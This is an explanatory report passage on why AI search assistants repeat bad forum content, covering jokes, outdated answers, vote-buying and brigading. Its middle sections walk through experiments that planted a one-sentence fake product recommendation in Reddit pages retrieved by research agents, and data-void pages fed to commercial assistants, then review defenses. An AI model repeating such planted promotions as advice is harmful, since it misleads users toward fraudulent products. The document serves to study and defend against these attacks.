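Suzgun and colleagues tested this weakness by adding a false detail to questions about real American and Canadian news. One question asked what share of the Project 2025 policy plan the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from a different organisation, so the correct choice was that there was not enough information to answer. Four models that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions did much worse on these. The figure for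 Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers comes from the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

| Model | Noticed the false detail (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

GPT-5, the weakest model, didn't point out the error in 64% of the questions. The paper's abstract describes this as accepting fabricated facts 64% of the time, which isn't quite the same thing. Grok, for example, failed to point out 41% of the errors but got only 30% of the questions wrong. The test used only 100 questions per model, all written to mislead, so it can't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer because they misremember something.

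### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, somebody searched for a way to stop cheese sliding off pizza. The Overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier.

A search system can easily retrieve a joke like this because it names the problem, offers a specific remedy and gives a quantity, as a sincere answer would. Nothing in its wording marks it as a joke, and readers recognise it as one because they know that people don't eat glue. On Reddit they can also see the replies and the tone of the subreddit, but a passage cut from the thread may include neither.

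AI Overviews also repeated satire from professional writers. Slashdot's *Google's AI Feeds People Answers From The Onion* relayed a report that the feature had drawn on the satirical newspaper less than two weeks after launching. In the best-known example, it advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that almost nobody had written seriously about eating rocks, and that a geology software company had republished The Onion's article on its own site. As with WKNA49, the site had no obvious indication that the text was a joke.

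Google made several changes within about a week. Reid wrote that the company had limited satire and humor, limited user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions, for which it would no longer show an Overview. She didn't publish a test of how well these changes worked. AI Overviews still often cited Reddit in Oumi's test almost two years later.

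### Can models recognise sarcasm in what they retrieve?

A model that recognises a joke may still rely on it. In 2024, Benjamin Reichman and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages in a sarcastic tone and gave them to question-answering models. They noted that language models can detect sarcasm but don't always take it into account when they answer. Telling the models to consider the writer's intent improved the results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a similar problem in the news test, where it often noticed a false detail and still chose a wrong answer.

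Reichman's models are now old, and sarcasm that a model writes on request is probably more obvious than the deadpan humor common on Reddit. No published test appears to measure how often late-2026 assistants take a real sarcastic comment for sincere advice. In the closest evidence, Luo and colleagues gave false texts to recent models, and the models chose wrong answers far less often when the text was blatantly false. If jokes work the same way, current models should mostly reject a joke about putting glue in pizza sauce. They could still accept a joke about a phone setting that doesn't exist, because nothing about it is absurd.

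### Heroin for pain

Some dangerous forum advice is neither a joke nor a rumour. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that Reddit Answers had responded to a question about heroin and pain that people sometimes use heroin for pain relief, and had quoted a user who credited the drug with saving their life. A health worker had warned about the assistant after seeing its suggestions beneath a post about managing pain without opioids.

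The person who wrote the quoted comment may have been honest. The general statement is also true in a narrow sense, since doctors in Britain prescribe pharmaceutical heroin, called diamorphine, for severe pain. The answer is dangerous because it leaves out facts such as the risk of overdose and the unknown strength of street heroin. People who died after trying the same thing can't post about it, so the remaining posts make heroin look safer than it is.

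In response, Reddit stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath users' posts. This protects people who would otherwise come across an answer while reading something else, but it doesn't make the assistant better at telling one person's experience from medical advice.

### How common are such answers?

A single incident shows that an assistant can fail in a particular way, but not how often. Suppose an assistant gives 100 million answers a day and one in a million is absurd. Users could then post a hundred new screenshots every day, although a typical user might never see such an answer. People also share the funniest failures, and some type odd questions to produce them. An answer that misstates a cancellation fee is much less likely to make the news, even if such errors are thousands of times more common.

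Companies' own figures can mislead in the other direction. After the glue incident, Google reported that fewer than one in seven million searches with an AI Overview produced a violation of its content policies. A policy violation isn't the same as a wrong answer, and Oumi's later test found an error rate of 9%. Neither figure shows how many errors came from rumours, jokes or anecdotes on forums.

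### Outdated answers

Outdated posts are a less visible problem. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found 52,177 answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". A manual check of a sample of 669 found that 75% were obsolete.

That suggests about 39,000 obsolete answers, or 0.17% of the roughly 23 million on the site at the time. The true share must be higher, because the search could find an obsolete answer only if someone had used one of those words to complain about it.

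Readers flagged 58.4% of the answers in the collection as obsolete within 24 hours of posting. Software seldom changes that fast, so most of these answers were probably obsolete from the start. A live forum can catch such mistakes quickly. In one case, a commenter pointed out within two minutes that an answer used an obsolete function, and its writer corrected it. But new answers get more attention from the people in the thread, and the 58.4% is a share of only the obsolete answers that somebody noticed. Answers that went out of date years later may have had nobody left to flag them.

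Flagging an answer as obsolete seldom led to a correction. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, writers had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. Askers had accepted about 44% of the answers in the full collection, and the researchers found no case in which an asker switched to a better answer after the comment appeared. The only sign of a problem is therefore usually a comment under the answer, which an assistant will miss if it reads only a snippet or the answer itself.

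Old answers keep high scores because votes don't expire. Stack Overflow has acknowledged that a vote from the site's first day counts as much as one from today, and that older posts don't get enough downvotes to cancel years of upvotes. If an outdated answer has a score of 300 and gets no more votes, a correct new answer that gains 30 a year needs ten years to catch up, or longer if readers keep upvoting whichever answer is on top.

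In June 2022, Stack Overflow (2022) introduced an optional sort order for answers called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight. It expected this to help most with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript and less with stable ones such as C. Highest score first remained the default, so an assistant that fetches the default page will still find the highest-scoring answer at the top, even if its votes are old.

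Search engines can add to the advantage of old threads because they tend to favor pages that many other sites link to, and a thread from 2014 has had more time to collect links than one from last month. The older thread's title may also match the question as well as it did in 2014. Some assistants don't compensate for this. ChatGPT, for example, accepted threads up to ten years old when it searched r/whatnotapp.

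Filtering by date would remove some outdated answers, but it would also remove good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish answers that no longer work at all from those that still work for people with older software. One commenter described an answer as obsolete from version 3.0.0 of Rails, a framework for building websites, so the answer was still right for anyone using an earlier version. An assistant needs to know which version the user has, and it can't learn that from the age of the post.

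A recent date doesn't guarantee current advice either. *Towards Recency Ranking in Community Question Answering* (2017) defines a fresh answer as one whose content is up to date, regardless of when it was written. A ten-year-old answer revised last month can therefore be fresh. By the same definition, many of the answers in Zhang and Wang's collection were already out of date when posted.

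## How easily can votes and threads be manipulated to change an answer?

People who profit from a wrong answer can vote up a forum comment that supports it, or add their own comment to a page that assistants already read. Experiments on Reddit show that a few early votes can affect how far a post spreads. In a simulation, one added sentence got the name of an invented product into 22 to 37% of AI research reports. Companies are already trying this on real threads, but nobody seems to have measured how often it changes what a commercial assistant tells people.

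### Four forms of manipulation

Suppose a rival provider wants Norvale's customers to believe that they can leave without paying a fee. Its sales staff could agree to upvote the comment that says "just give 30 days' notice". This is brigading, in which a group coordinates its votes or posts to change what a forum shows. Brigades are often unpaid, as when political activists target a thread. The rival could also buy votes from someone who controls many accounts, or promote itself covertly by having an employee pose as a former Norvale customer who is happy with his new provider. Automated accounts, or bots, can do any of this voting and posting.

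404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a service that used AI to recommend products in Reddit comments. Reddit said this kind of manipulation broke its rules.

Companies can also post openly. Axios reported that Sonos, General Motors and Spotify were among those that had joined Reddit to correct errors or answer customers. Readers who see a company's name on a comment can take its interests into account, but an assistant may leave out the name when it turns the comment into general advice.

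Reddit's own assistant mostly picks comments with high scores, so bought votes might get a comment into its answers, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. An assistant that reads only a search snippet may not see the score. Text planted in a thread can change an answer without any votes if the search engine already returns that page.

### How far a few votes go

Weninger, a computer scientist, wrote a program that gave random upvotes and downvotes to new Reddit posts. Collins reported the results for 93,019 posts in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5.2%. Unlike readers in the *Social Influence Bias* experiment, Reddit's users evidently didn't fully make up for unfair downvotes.

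An extra 11% adds less than one point to a post with a score of five. The effect on the most popular posts is more important because they get most of the readers. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) found that a post with one random upvote was 24.6% more likely than an untreated post to reach a score of 2,000. Random downvotes made no difference to a post's chance of reaching that score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the effect of early votes to Reddit's default ranking, which makes posts with those votes more visible, so they get more votes.

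Extra votes count for more in a small community, where scores are low. Under the logarithmic ranking code that Reddit once published, nine extra votes on a post with a score of 1 were worth twelve and a half hours of freshness, but on a post with a score of 1,000 they were worth only

$$45{,}000 \times \log_{10}\frac{1009}{1000} \approx 175 \text{ seconds}$$

Tests with fake accounts fit this pattern. In an experiment described in Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*, researchers used 50 fake accounts. They easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security subreddit, but had less success in the much busier r/worldnews. Even there they could push posts down, in one case from a score of 70 to 30. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that two journalists spent just under $200 on fake accounts and used them to upvote a news story they had made up, which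 quickly reached the front page of r/UnitedKingdom.

In The Next Web (2017), a publicity firm described buying upvotes for a post that became the most popular on r/politics. The firm says over 50 media outlets covered the story within days. But it had also sent the link to more than 20,000 media contacts, so we can't tell from its account how much the votes contributed to the coverage.

All these results are about a decade old, and they concern visibility on Reddit, not the effect on assistants. An old thread may be easier to manipulate than a front page. Few people still vote in the Norvale thread from 2023, so a few dozen fake votes could lift another comment above the one with a score of 41, and hardly anyone would notice.

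### What Reddit catches and what it misses

Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*). In the first quarter of 2026, its automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day (The Star, *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, 2026). Reddit also removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*).

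These figures count only what Reddit found, so two million votes a day could be nearly all the fake votes or a small part of them. Reddit also says users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, but it presumably can't count spam it never recognised. Removal can also come too late. If Reddit revokes a fake vote or deletes a comment on Tuesday, an assistant that retrieved the thread on Monday has already used it, and a search engine may keep the old copy for longer.

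Many fake accounts achieve little even while they are active. In 2018, Reddit listed 944 accounts it had linked to Russian trolls. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* found that 662 of them (70%) had no karma, the points users gain when others upvote their posts. The most successful account had 99,493 points.

A University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, shows that well-written AI comments can go undetected for several months. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. In some, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a survivor of sexual assault. The moderators learned of the experiment in 2025, when the researchers told them. The Washington Post (2025) reported that the university had confirmed an ethics committee reviewed the project. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben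 Lee, wrote that the company wanted to hold the researchers accountable.

Reddit's systems had already caught and removed some of the accounts, but the others kept posting. The researchers reported in their draft paper that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, because the subreddit's rules forbid them from accusing each other of using AI. But the moderators, who were free to investigate, didn't uncover the experiment either.

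Commercial campaigns are harder to hide because they have to mention the product. A moderator of the weight-loss subreddit r/loseit told The Verge in August 2026 that this usually exposes advertisers. He said they use exact names and keywords, while an ordinary user might not even name the brand of a new smartwatch.

### One sentence on a page that agents already read

Zhang and colleagues tested whether text planted on a forum page gets into an assistant's answer. For each of eleven topics, they identified the user-generated page that an open deep-research agent retrieved most often. They invented a product or business and had a model recommend it in about 13 words.

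They used software to intercept the search results and add the sentence to the chosen page's snippet whenever the search engine returned that page, without posting the recommendations anywhere. The agent received the sentence only if one of its searches returned the page.

For questions about Mexican food near Austin, the planted sentence advised readers to choose Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The agent Co-STORM then called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page, presenting one anonymous sentence as a general opinion. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

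| Agent | Altered page returned, % of all runs | Invented name in report, % of runs that returned the page | Invented name in report, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

The last column is the best estimate of how often someone asking one of these questions would read the invented name. According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted content in 38 to 51% of reports. Those figures are from the middle column, which shows the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the page came up. No report named the product in the other runs.

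Citations are a poor measure of the planted sentence's influence. Agents cited the altered page in 34 to 61% of all runs, but the page also contained genuine comments, so they might have cited it without the planted sentence. Co-STORM cited the page every time its search returned it, but named the product in only about half of those reports.

When the researchers altered three pages per topic, 33 to 46% of all reports named the product. When they altered every page retrieved from a whole subreddit or forum section, the share was 20 to 51%. Planting more text didn't always have more effect. With this wider attack, OmniThink received planted text in 86% of runs but named the product slightly less often than when the researchers altered only one page.

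The Norvale customer's question resembles the ones about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, where the planted sentence promoted CancelEase, an invented cancellation service. OmniThink told the user that some customers seek "third-party services such as CancelEase" to minimise hassle and potential fees. If a fraudster ran a site with a name like that, a customer who followed the advice might hand over her account details.

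### Whole threads and different topics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a planted sentence has less influence in a long thread than in a 25-word snippet. They gave the agents complete Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words, and added about 130 words of promotion to the end of three threads per topic. The promotion made up only 0.5 to 3.9% of the text the agents retrieved, but the invented name appeared in 30 to 53% of the runs that returned an altered thread, and in 18 to 31% of all runs.

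The fairest comparison is with the snippet test that also altered three pages. Among runs that returned an altered page, reports included the invented name 9 to 12 percentage points less often with full threads than with snippets. The genuine comments therefore seem to have offered some protection, although the planted text was also ten times as long.

Results differed widely by topic. The next table shows how often the report contained the invented name when the page was retrieved in the earlier test with one altered snippet.

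| Topic | Co-STORM (%) | STORM (%) | OmniThink (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 40.0 |
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Cancelling Comcast | 41.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Cryptocurrency investments | 30.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Comparing two vacuum cleaners | 14.3 | 18.2 | page never returned |

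Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, while models less readily accept an unknown cryptocurrency. That is plausible, but many of these percentages come from very few runs. The 88.9% for brunch is eight reports out of nine. In a test of different text lengths on the Comcast questions, a version with about 13 words got the invented name into 72% of Co-STORM's reports, compared with 41% in the main test, so the exact wording, or chance, appears to make a large difference.

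The altered page almost never came up for weight-loss and muscle-building supplements, but planted text came up more often in a later test on supplements. After moderators of a supplements subreddit reported that companies were already planting text, the researchers drew 460 questions from posts on r/Supplements, r/Peptides and similar communities, keeping only those about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence that they work. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of the questions (21.5%), and 46 of its reports (10% of the total) named a compound that doesn't exist.

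The two supplement results probably differ because health authorities dominate search results about weight loss, while searches about an unapproved peptide may return mostly users' posts. The 10% also counts every report that named the compound, even those that didn't endorse it. In one example, the agent wrote only that some users had switched to the compound and found it better for energy and recovery.

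### What the simulation leaves out

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports. Current models may be harder to fool, although the newer models that Luo and colleagues tested still often accepted plausible false text. The researchers didn't attack any commercial agent, because that would have required publishing planted text on the live web. The risk probably varies between commercial agents, since Gemini Deep Research cites user-generated pages far more often than OpenAI Deep Research does.

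The simulation also left out moderation and the delay before a search engine stores a new comment. In the snippet test, the planted sentence appeared in the snippet every time the page came up, but a real search engine chooses an extract to suit the query and may well pass over a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The paper calls placing the text at the end conservative, which is right for full threads, but the snippet test favors the attacker.

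If 40% of planted comments stay up long enough for a search engine to store the page, and the search engine then chooses the planted sentence for its snippet half the time, the share of STORM's reports that name the product would fall from 37.1% to about 7.4% (0.4 × 0.5 × 37.1%). Both assumptions are invented, and the true values could be much higher or lower.

Real attackers can also use methods the experiment didn't include, such as buying votes to move a comment up the page or posting the same claim from several accounts. Repetition can make models prefer a weaker source over a stronger one.

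In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that attacking these systems "really is that simple". Zhang overstated the problem by saying that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government site almost the same. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favored government offices over social media users when neither claim was repeated.

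### Topics with few other sources

An experiment from October 2026 tested commercial assistants on the live web, but with ordinary web pages instead of forum posts. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, which are topics on which a search finds little or no reliable material. They set up 56 such cases, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

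The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always with a citation. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established sites that search engines index automatically and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted for indexing. For the remaining pages, which were on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own, the rate was about 8% if the three groups were the same size. Getting a search engine to find the page therefore seems to be a large part of the attacker's problem.

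The user's tone made little difference. Skeptical questions slightly reduced the success rate and increased warnings, but across the whole experiment, the assistants flagged only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used.

The 31% includes responses that warned about the page and a few that only listed the link, so it isn't the share of false answers. Every question contained the obscure term, so the results apply to people who have already heard the term and want to look it up.

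In the paper's example, someone tells parents on a forum that only "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, helped their own child, and urges them to research it for themselves. A worried parent then asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe, and the only pages about it are the seller's.

A planted thread could also fill the void directly. Reddit is an old site that search engines index heavily, so its threads may behave more like the visible pages in this experiment than like those on unknown sites, though Guerra and colleagues didn't test that. If Mohanadasan is right that assistants rely on a subreddit mainly when there is little else to cite, forums influence answers most on the topics where a planted thread has the fewest competing sources.

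### Companies on Reddit

In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these treatments were using the subreddit to influence AI search, a practice marketers call answer engine optimisation.

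A moderator described campaigns in which someone asks a broad question that attracts many genuine replies, and accounts working for a brand then mention the brand in comments that look spontaneous. According to the extracts on Slashdot, some of these accounts have ordinary posting histories, and some agencies pay real people to post. The moderator relied mostly on recognising patterns and worried about punishing innocent users.

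The same subreddit's moderator gave 404 Media the example of a post that included screenshots from a peptide-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After the post received comments, its writer added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believes that the app's creators wrote the post and that bots wrote some of the comments.

Moderators of other subreddits told The Verge similar stories. On r/SkincareAddiction, an account repeatedly recommended one company's acne spray, even in threads about unrelated products. A member noticed and warned the others, and the moderators began to hold back posts that mentioned the brand. The company didn't respond to The Verge's questions, so it isn't certain who ran the account.

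The account's posting history exposed it, but such checks are becoming harder. Reddit now lets users hide their history, and moderators have seen bot farms exploit this, according to PPC Land.

In one week, moderators of r/indieheads, a music subreddit, found four accounts that they believed belonged to record labels. They then set up a scheme that lets labels take part under their own names, and dozens have signed up. The Verge notes that the labels may have been trying to reach fans, without thinking about AI. Covert promotion on Reddit is much older than AI search, so a fake review isn't by itself evidence of an attempt to influence assistants.

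These accounts are good evidence that companies promote products covertly. They don't show how often the promotion changes an assistant's answer, and neither do marketers' own claims. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM writes Reddit content for brands, says ChatGPT has cited the company's posts, some within a day of publication. She also told Bloomberg, in the article The Star published, that Reddit had since removed some of those posts.

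Her account makes it plausible that planted posts can reach ChatGPT before Reddit removes them. But she didn't say how many of the agency's posts ChatGPT never cited, and agencies have little reason to advertise their failures. ChatGPT can also cite a post without recommending the brand, or recommend a brand it would have recommended anyway. Measuring a campaign's effect would require comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the campaign, alongside its answers about similar brands that ran none. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction who has worked in marketing, told The Verge that "with AEO right now, no one knows exactly how to do it."

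### What the companies replied

Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content and fake accounts for 20 years. It added that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users see that a post isn't authentic. That risk may deter a brand that cares about its reputation, but it matters less to a seller who can start again under another name.

Google told The Verge that its ranking gives Reddit no special preference. It also said that its protections against manipulation, which cover its AI features too, have kept results "99% spam-free for years". A low spam rate can still affect many answers when an agent reads many pages. STORM, for example, retrieved about 28 pages per question. If 1% of results were spam, spread evenly, about 25% of questions would bring up at least one spam page ($1 - 0.99^{28}$). The actual figure depends on the subject, because spammers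 concentrate on topics where they can make money.

Neither The Verge's article nor 404 Media's report on the experiment includes a response from OpenAI.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of the post and comment removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Their efforts to stop manipulation can also exclude accurate information. For example, r/biohackers bans new posts about peptides, which keeps out covert sellers but also users who want to report a side effect. Adivi says she has become more suspicious of small brands, so an honest recommendation of a little-known product is now less likely to stay up for an assistant to find.

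## Which safeguards keep the benefit and reduce the errors?

Blocking forums keeps an assistant from repeating bad comments found there, but it also removes useful ones. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated sites, the reports' quality scores barely changed, but those scores didn't measure accuracy. Most other safeguards try to keep the useful posts and discard or discount the rest. Researchers have tested several of them, but rarely on real forum threads.

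### Detecting planted text

Some filters for retrieved text look for odd wording. In earlier attacks on retrieval systems, a program searched for strings of words that would push a page into the results, and these strings often read as gibberish. A language model can flag them because it gives each word a very low probability.

Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of fluency on 300 snippets that contained a planted recommendation and 300 genuine snippets of the same length. The planted snippets scored as more fluent on all three. A model had written the recommendations, whereas forum users make typos and drop words. A filter that rejects less fluent text would therefore remove genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

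Rejecting text that is too fluent wouldn't work well either. On the best measure, a planted snippet was more fluent than a genuine one in 67.5% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A filter that rejects every snippet more fluent than the average planted one would catch about half of the planted text but, if the scores follow a bell curve, would also discard about 31% of the genuine snippets. If one snippet in every hundred is planted, the filter would discard about 60 genuine snippets for each planted one it catches.

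A developer could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls if the assistant screened only user-generated pages, and 33 to 61% if it screened everything. They didn't test how much planted text the screening would catch. It could easily miss a line like the one about Sol Azteca, which reads like any genuine restaurant tip. A small classifier built for the task would take less computing power to run, but nobody has the labeled examples of planted and genuine comments to train it on.

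Checking the finished report for a planted name didn't look promising. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, reports with a planted name scored 0.86 to 0.89 against clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. That comparison is lenient, since answers to the same question should be more alike than answers to different ones. But an invented restaurant changes perhaps one sentence in a 550-word report, so overall similarity was unlikely to reveal it.

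It might work better for an assistant to look for a business in a second, independent source before recommending it. This check would have stopped the recommendation of Sol Azteca, but it would also exclude a real restaurant that only locals have written about. A fraudster could also get past it by building a website.

### Keeping the pages that agree

Another approach compares the retrieved pages with each other. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, had a model answer the question ten times, using a different page each time. A smaller model then checked all 45 pairs of answers for contradictions. The method keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and uses those pages to produce the final answer. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.

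To test it, they hid instructions in one of the ten pages that told the model to give a wrong answer. These are GPT-4o-mini's results on one set of factual questions:

| | No attack (% correct) | Top page altered (% correct) | Tenth page altered (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages used | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| Only pages that agree | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

The protection barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. But it needs eleven model calls instead of one, and its mathematical guarantee assumes that an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages.

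The method's other assumptions hold less well for forum threads. Shen and colleagues expect a planted answer to contradict the honest ones, but a planted "try Sol Azteca" doesn't contradict an honest "try Suerte", a real restaurant in Austin. They also rely on search rank because getting a new page to the top of the results is hard, but someone who comments on a popular thread gets that thread's rank without having to do that.

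The method can also do harm when nobody is attacking. If eight pages repeat "just give 30 days' notice" and only the contract and one customer's bill mention a fee, the method discards the contract and the bill. It suits questions for which most of the retrieved pages are right, and the Norvale customer can't assume that they are.

### Weighting sources by their record

A source with a good record could count for more than one vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate that record without human fact-checkers. They put a set of test questions to every source and take a vote on each answer, with all sources equal at first. The reliability of source $i$ is then

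$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{number of its answers that match the vote}}{\text{number of questions it answers}}$$

One safeguard is to take a vote among sources, then repeat it with the more reliable sources counting for more, recalculating until the figures settle. In one example, two sources said a television series would return in November 2018 and one said November 2017. A plain vote wrongly picks 2018. The first two sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the third had 0.89, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

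When GPT-4o-mini consulted all 1,000 sources in a simulation, it made 1,000 calls per question and answered 78.0% of questions correctly. When it consulted sources from most to least reliable and stopped after finding four with relevant information, it made about nine calls per question and answered 76.8% correctly.

The closest test to a forum used an account on X that shares breaking news. Of its 244 posts from early January 2025, 73.8% were true, and the method estimated 66.0%. The method judged 79.5% of the posts correctly, only 5.7 percentage points better than calling every post true. It did much better on claims by two politicians (about 95% and 93% correct), which news sites had covered heavily.

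Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialized topics are difficult because there is little to check a source against. On these topics, an assistant often has only forum threads to cite. Most forum users also have no track record to assess. The customer who reported the $180 bill, for example, may never have posted about Norvale before.

A source's reliability record can go out of date, for example when somebody hijacks a reliable account. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that, after every question, updates the reliability scores of the sources it used.

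*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a cruder method, which multiplies each page's relevance by a fixed number for its type of source and ignores individual records. Suppose a Reddit thread has a relevance of 0.9 and Norvale's contract 0.6. If the multipliers are 0.5 for forums and 1 for official documents, the contract ranks higher, with a score of 0.6 against 0.45. This takes little computation, but it applies the same multiplier to the best and worst comments on Reddit.

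### Votes and expertise as weights

Developers could use votes to separate reliable comments from unreliable ones within a site, and some already use them. *ComRAG* (2025) mentions a system whose training treated community votes as rewards. Such training could teach a model to recommend insecure code on questions like the ones about Java encryption, where insecure answers had higher average scores.

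Votes also influence which posts an assistant finds. Goyal and colleagues found that, even among posts they knew to be relevant, Reddit Answers more easily retrieved those the community had amplified. A developer who then ranks the retrieved posts by score counts popularity twice.

Weighting by expertise makes more sense in principle, but the tools for finding experts are weak. *Towards Robust Expert Finding in Community Question Answering Platforms* (2025) reports that choosing whoever had answered the most similar earlier question identified the right expert in only about 23% of cases. A more elaborate system did better, but the study treated the people who had answered a question as the experts on it, so it measures who is likely to reply, not whether the reply would be correct.

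### Training a model to discount repetition

In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models favored a social media user's claim over a government record when the claim appeared twice. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't fix this, so the researchers retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B.

They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student. Each training example showed a conflict between two tables in two versions. In one version each table appeared once, and in the other, one of the tables appeared twice. The student had to give the same answer probabilities in both versions as the teacher gave without repetition. The quantity that training minimizes is

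$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D(T_{\text{once}}\,\|\,S_{\text{once}}) + 0.8\,D(T_{\text{once}}\,\|\,S_{\text{repeated}})$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are, with zero when they are identical. The second term has the larger weight and penalizes the student for changing its answer because of a repeated table.

The training used conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government offices and social media users. The researchers also added an instruction to consider how credible each source was. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, repetition shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points before training and 9.6 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's ordinary preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so 72.5% of that preference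 remained. When government offices conflicted with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the small preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

Schuster and colleagues point out that a program that deleted duplicate tables would have done as well as their method in this test. The method could be more useful on threads, where people repeat a claim in different words, but they haven't tried it there or on a larger model.

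This training might also make a model discount repeated claims too much. A model needs to distinguish 200 customers who each report an outage from one claim that 199 people copied, and this training doesn't teach it how.

### Choosing sources by question

Assistants would avoid much of the risk if they used forums only for questions that forums answer well. Judging by the evidence on when forum answers are correct, these are mostly questions about what something is like to use and about fixes the asker can test. For questions about doses, legal rights and safety, assistants should use institutional sources. Even a correct forum answer adds little on these topics, because an official page usually has the same information.

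A single question often needs both official sources and forum posts. The Norvale customer wants to know what fee the contract sets, whether the company may legally charge it, and which department might waive it. The first answer is in the contract, the second comes from a regulator, and probably only other customers can give the third. An assistant would have to choose its sources separately for each part.

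Telling a model which sites to trust has little effect. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to only 21%. A site filter in the search settings doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

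The Icelandic study also shows a drawback of a strict list. The service tried to answer each of 287 questions twice, once from web search and once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked, mostly as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the question, in which case the model declined to answer. Web answers that read well and fitted the question were no more likely than others to have sound sources.

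Source selection seems to depend mostly on the company behind the assistant. Seo and colleagues found that differences between the five companies they tested accounted for 96% of the variation in how suitable the models' sources were. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources in 18% of citations, compared with 34% for its ordinary model, but the two models' shares of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. A better model is therefore unlikely to fix the choice of sources unless the company also changes how it searches.

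Google comes closest to describing such a choice in its documents. In 2024 it said it had limited user-generated content in AI Overviews where the advice could mislead. More recently, Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced previews of public discussions, such as a photography forum's tips on shooting the northern lights, for searches where people want advice from others. Neither document gives a rule for which questions qualify. OpenAI leaves the decision to developers, who can set their own site filters when they use its search tool.

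### Showing readers where a claim came from

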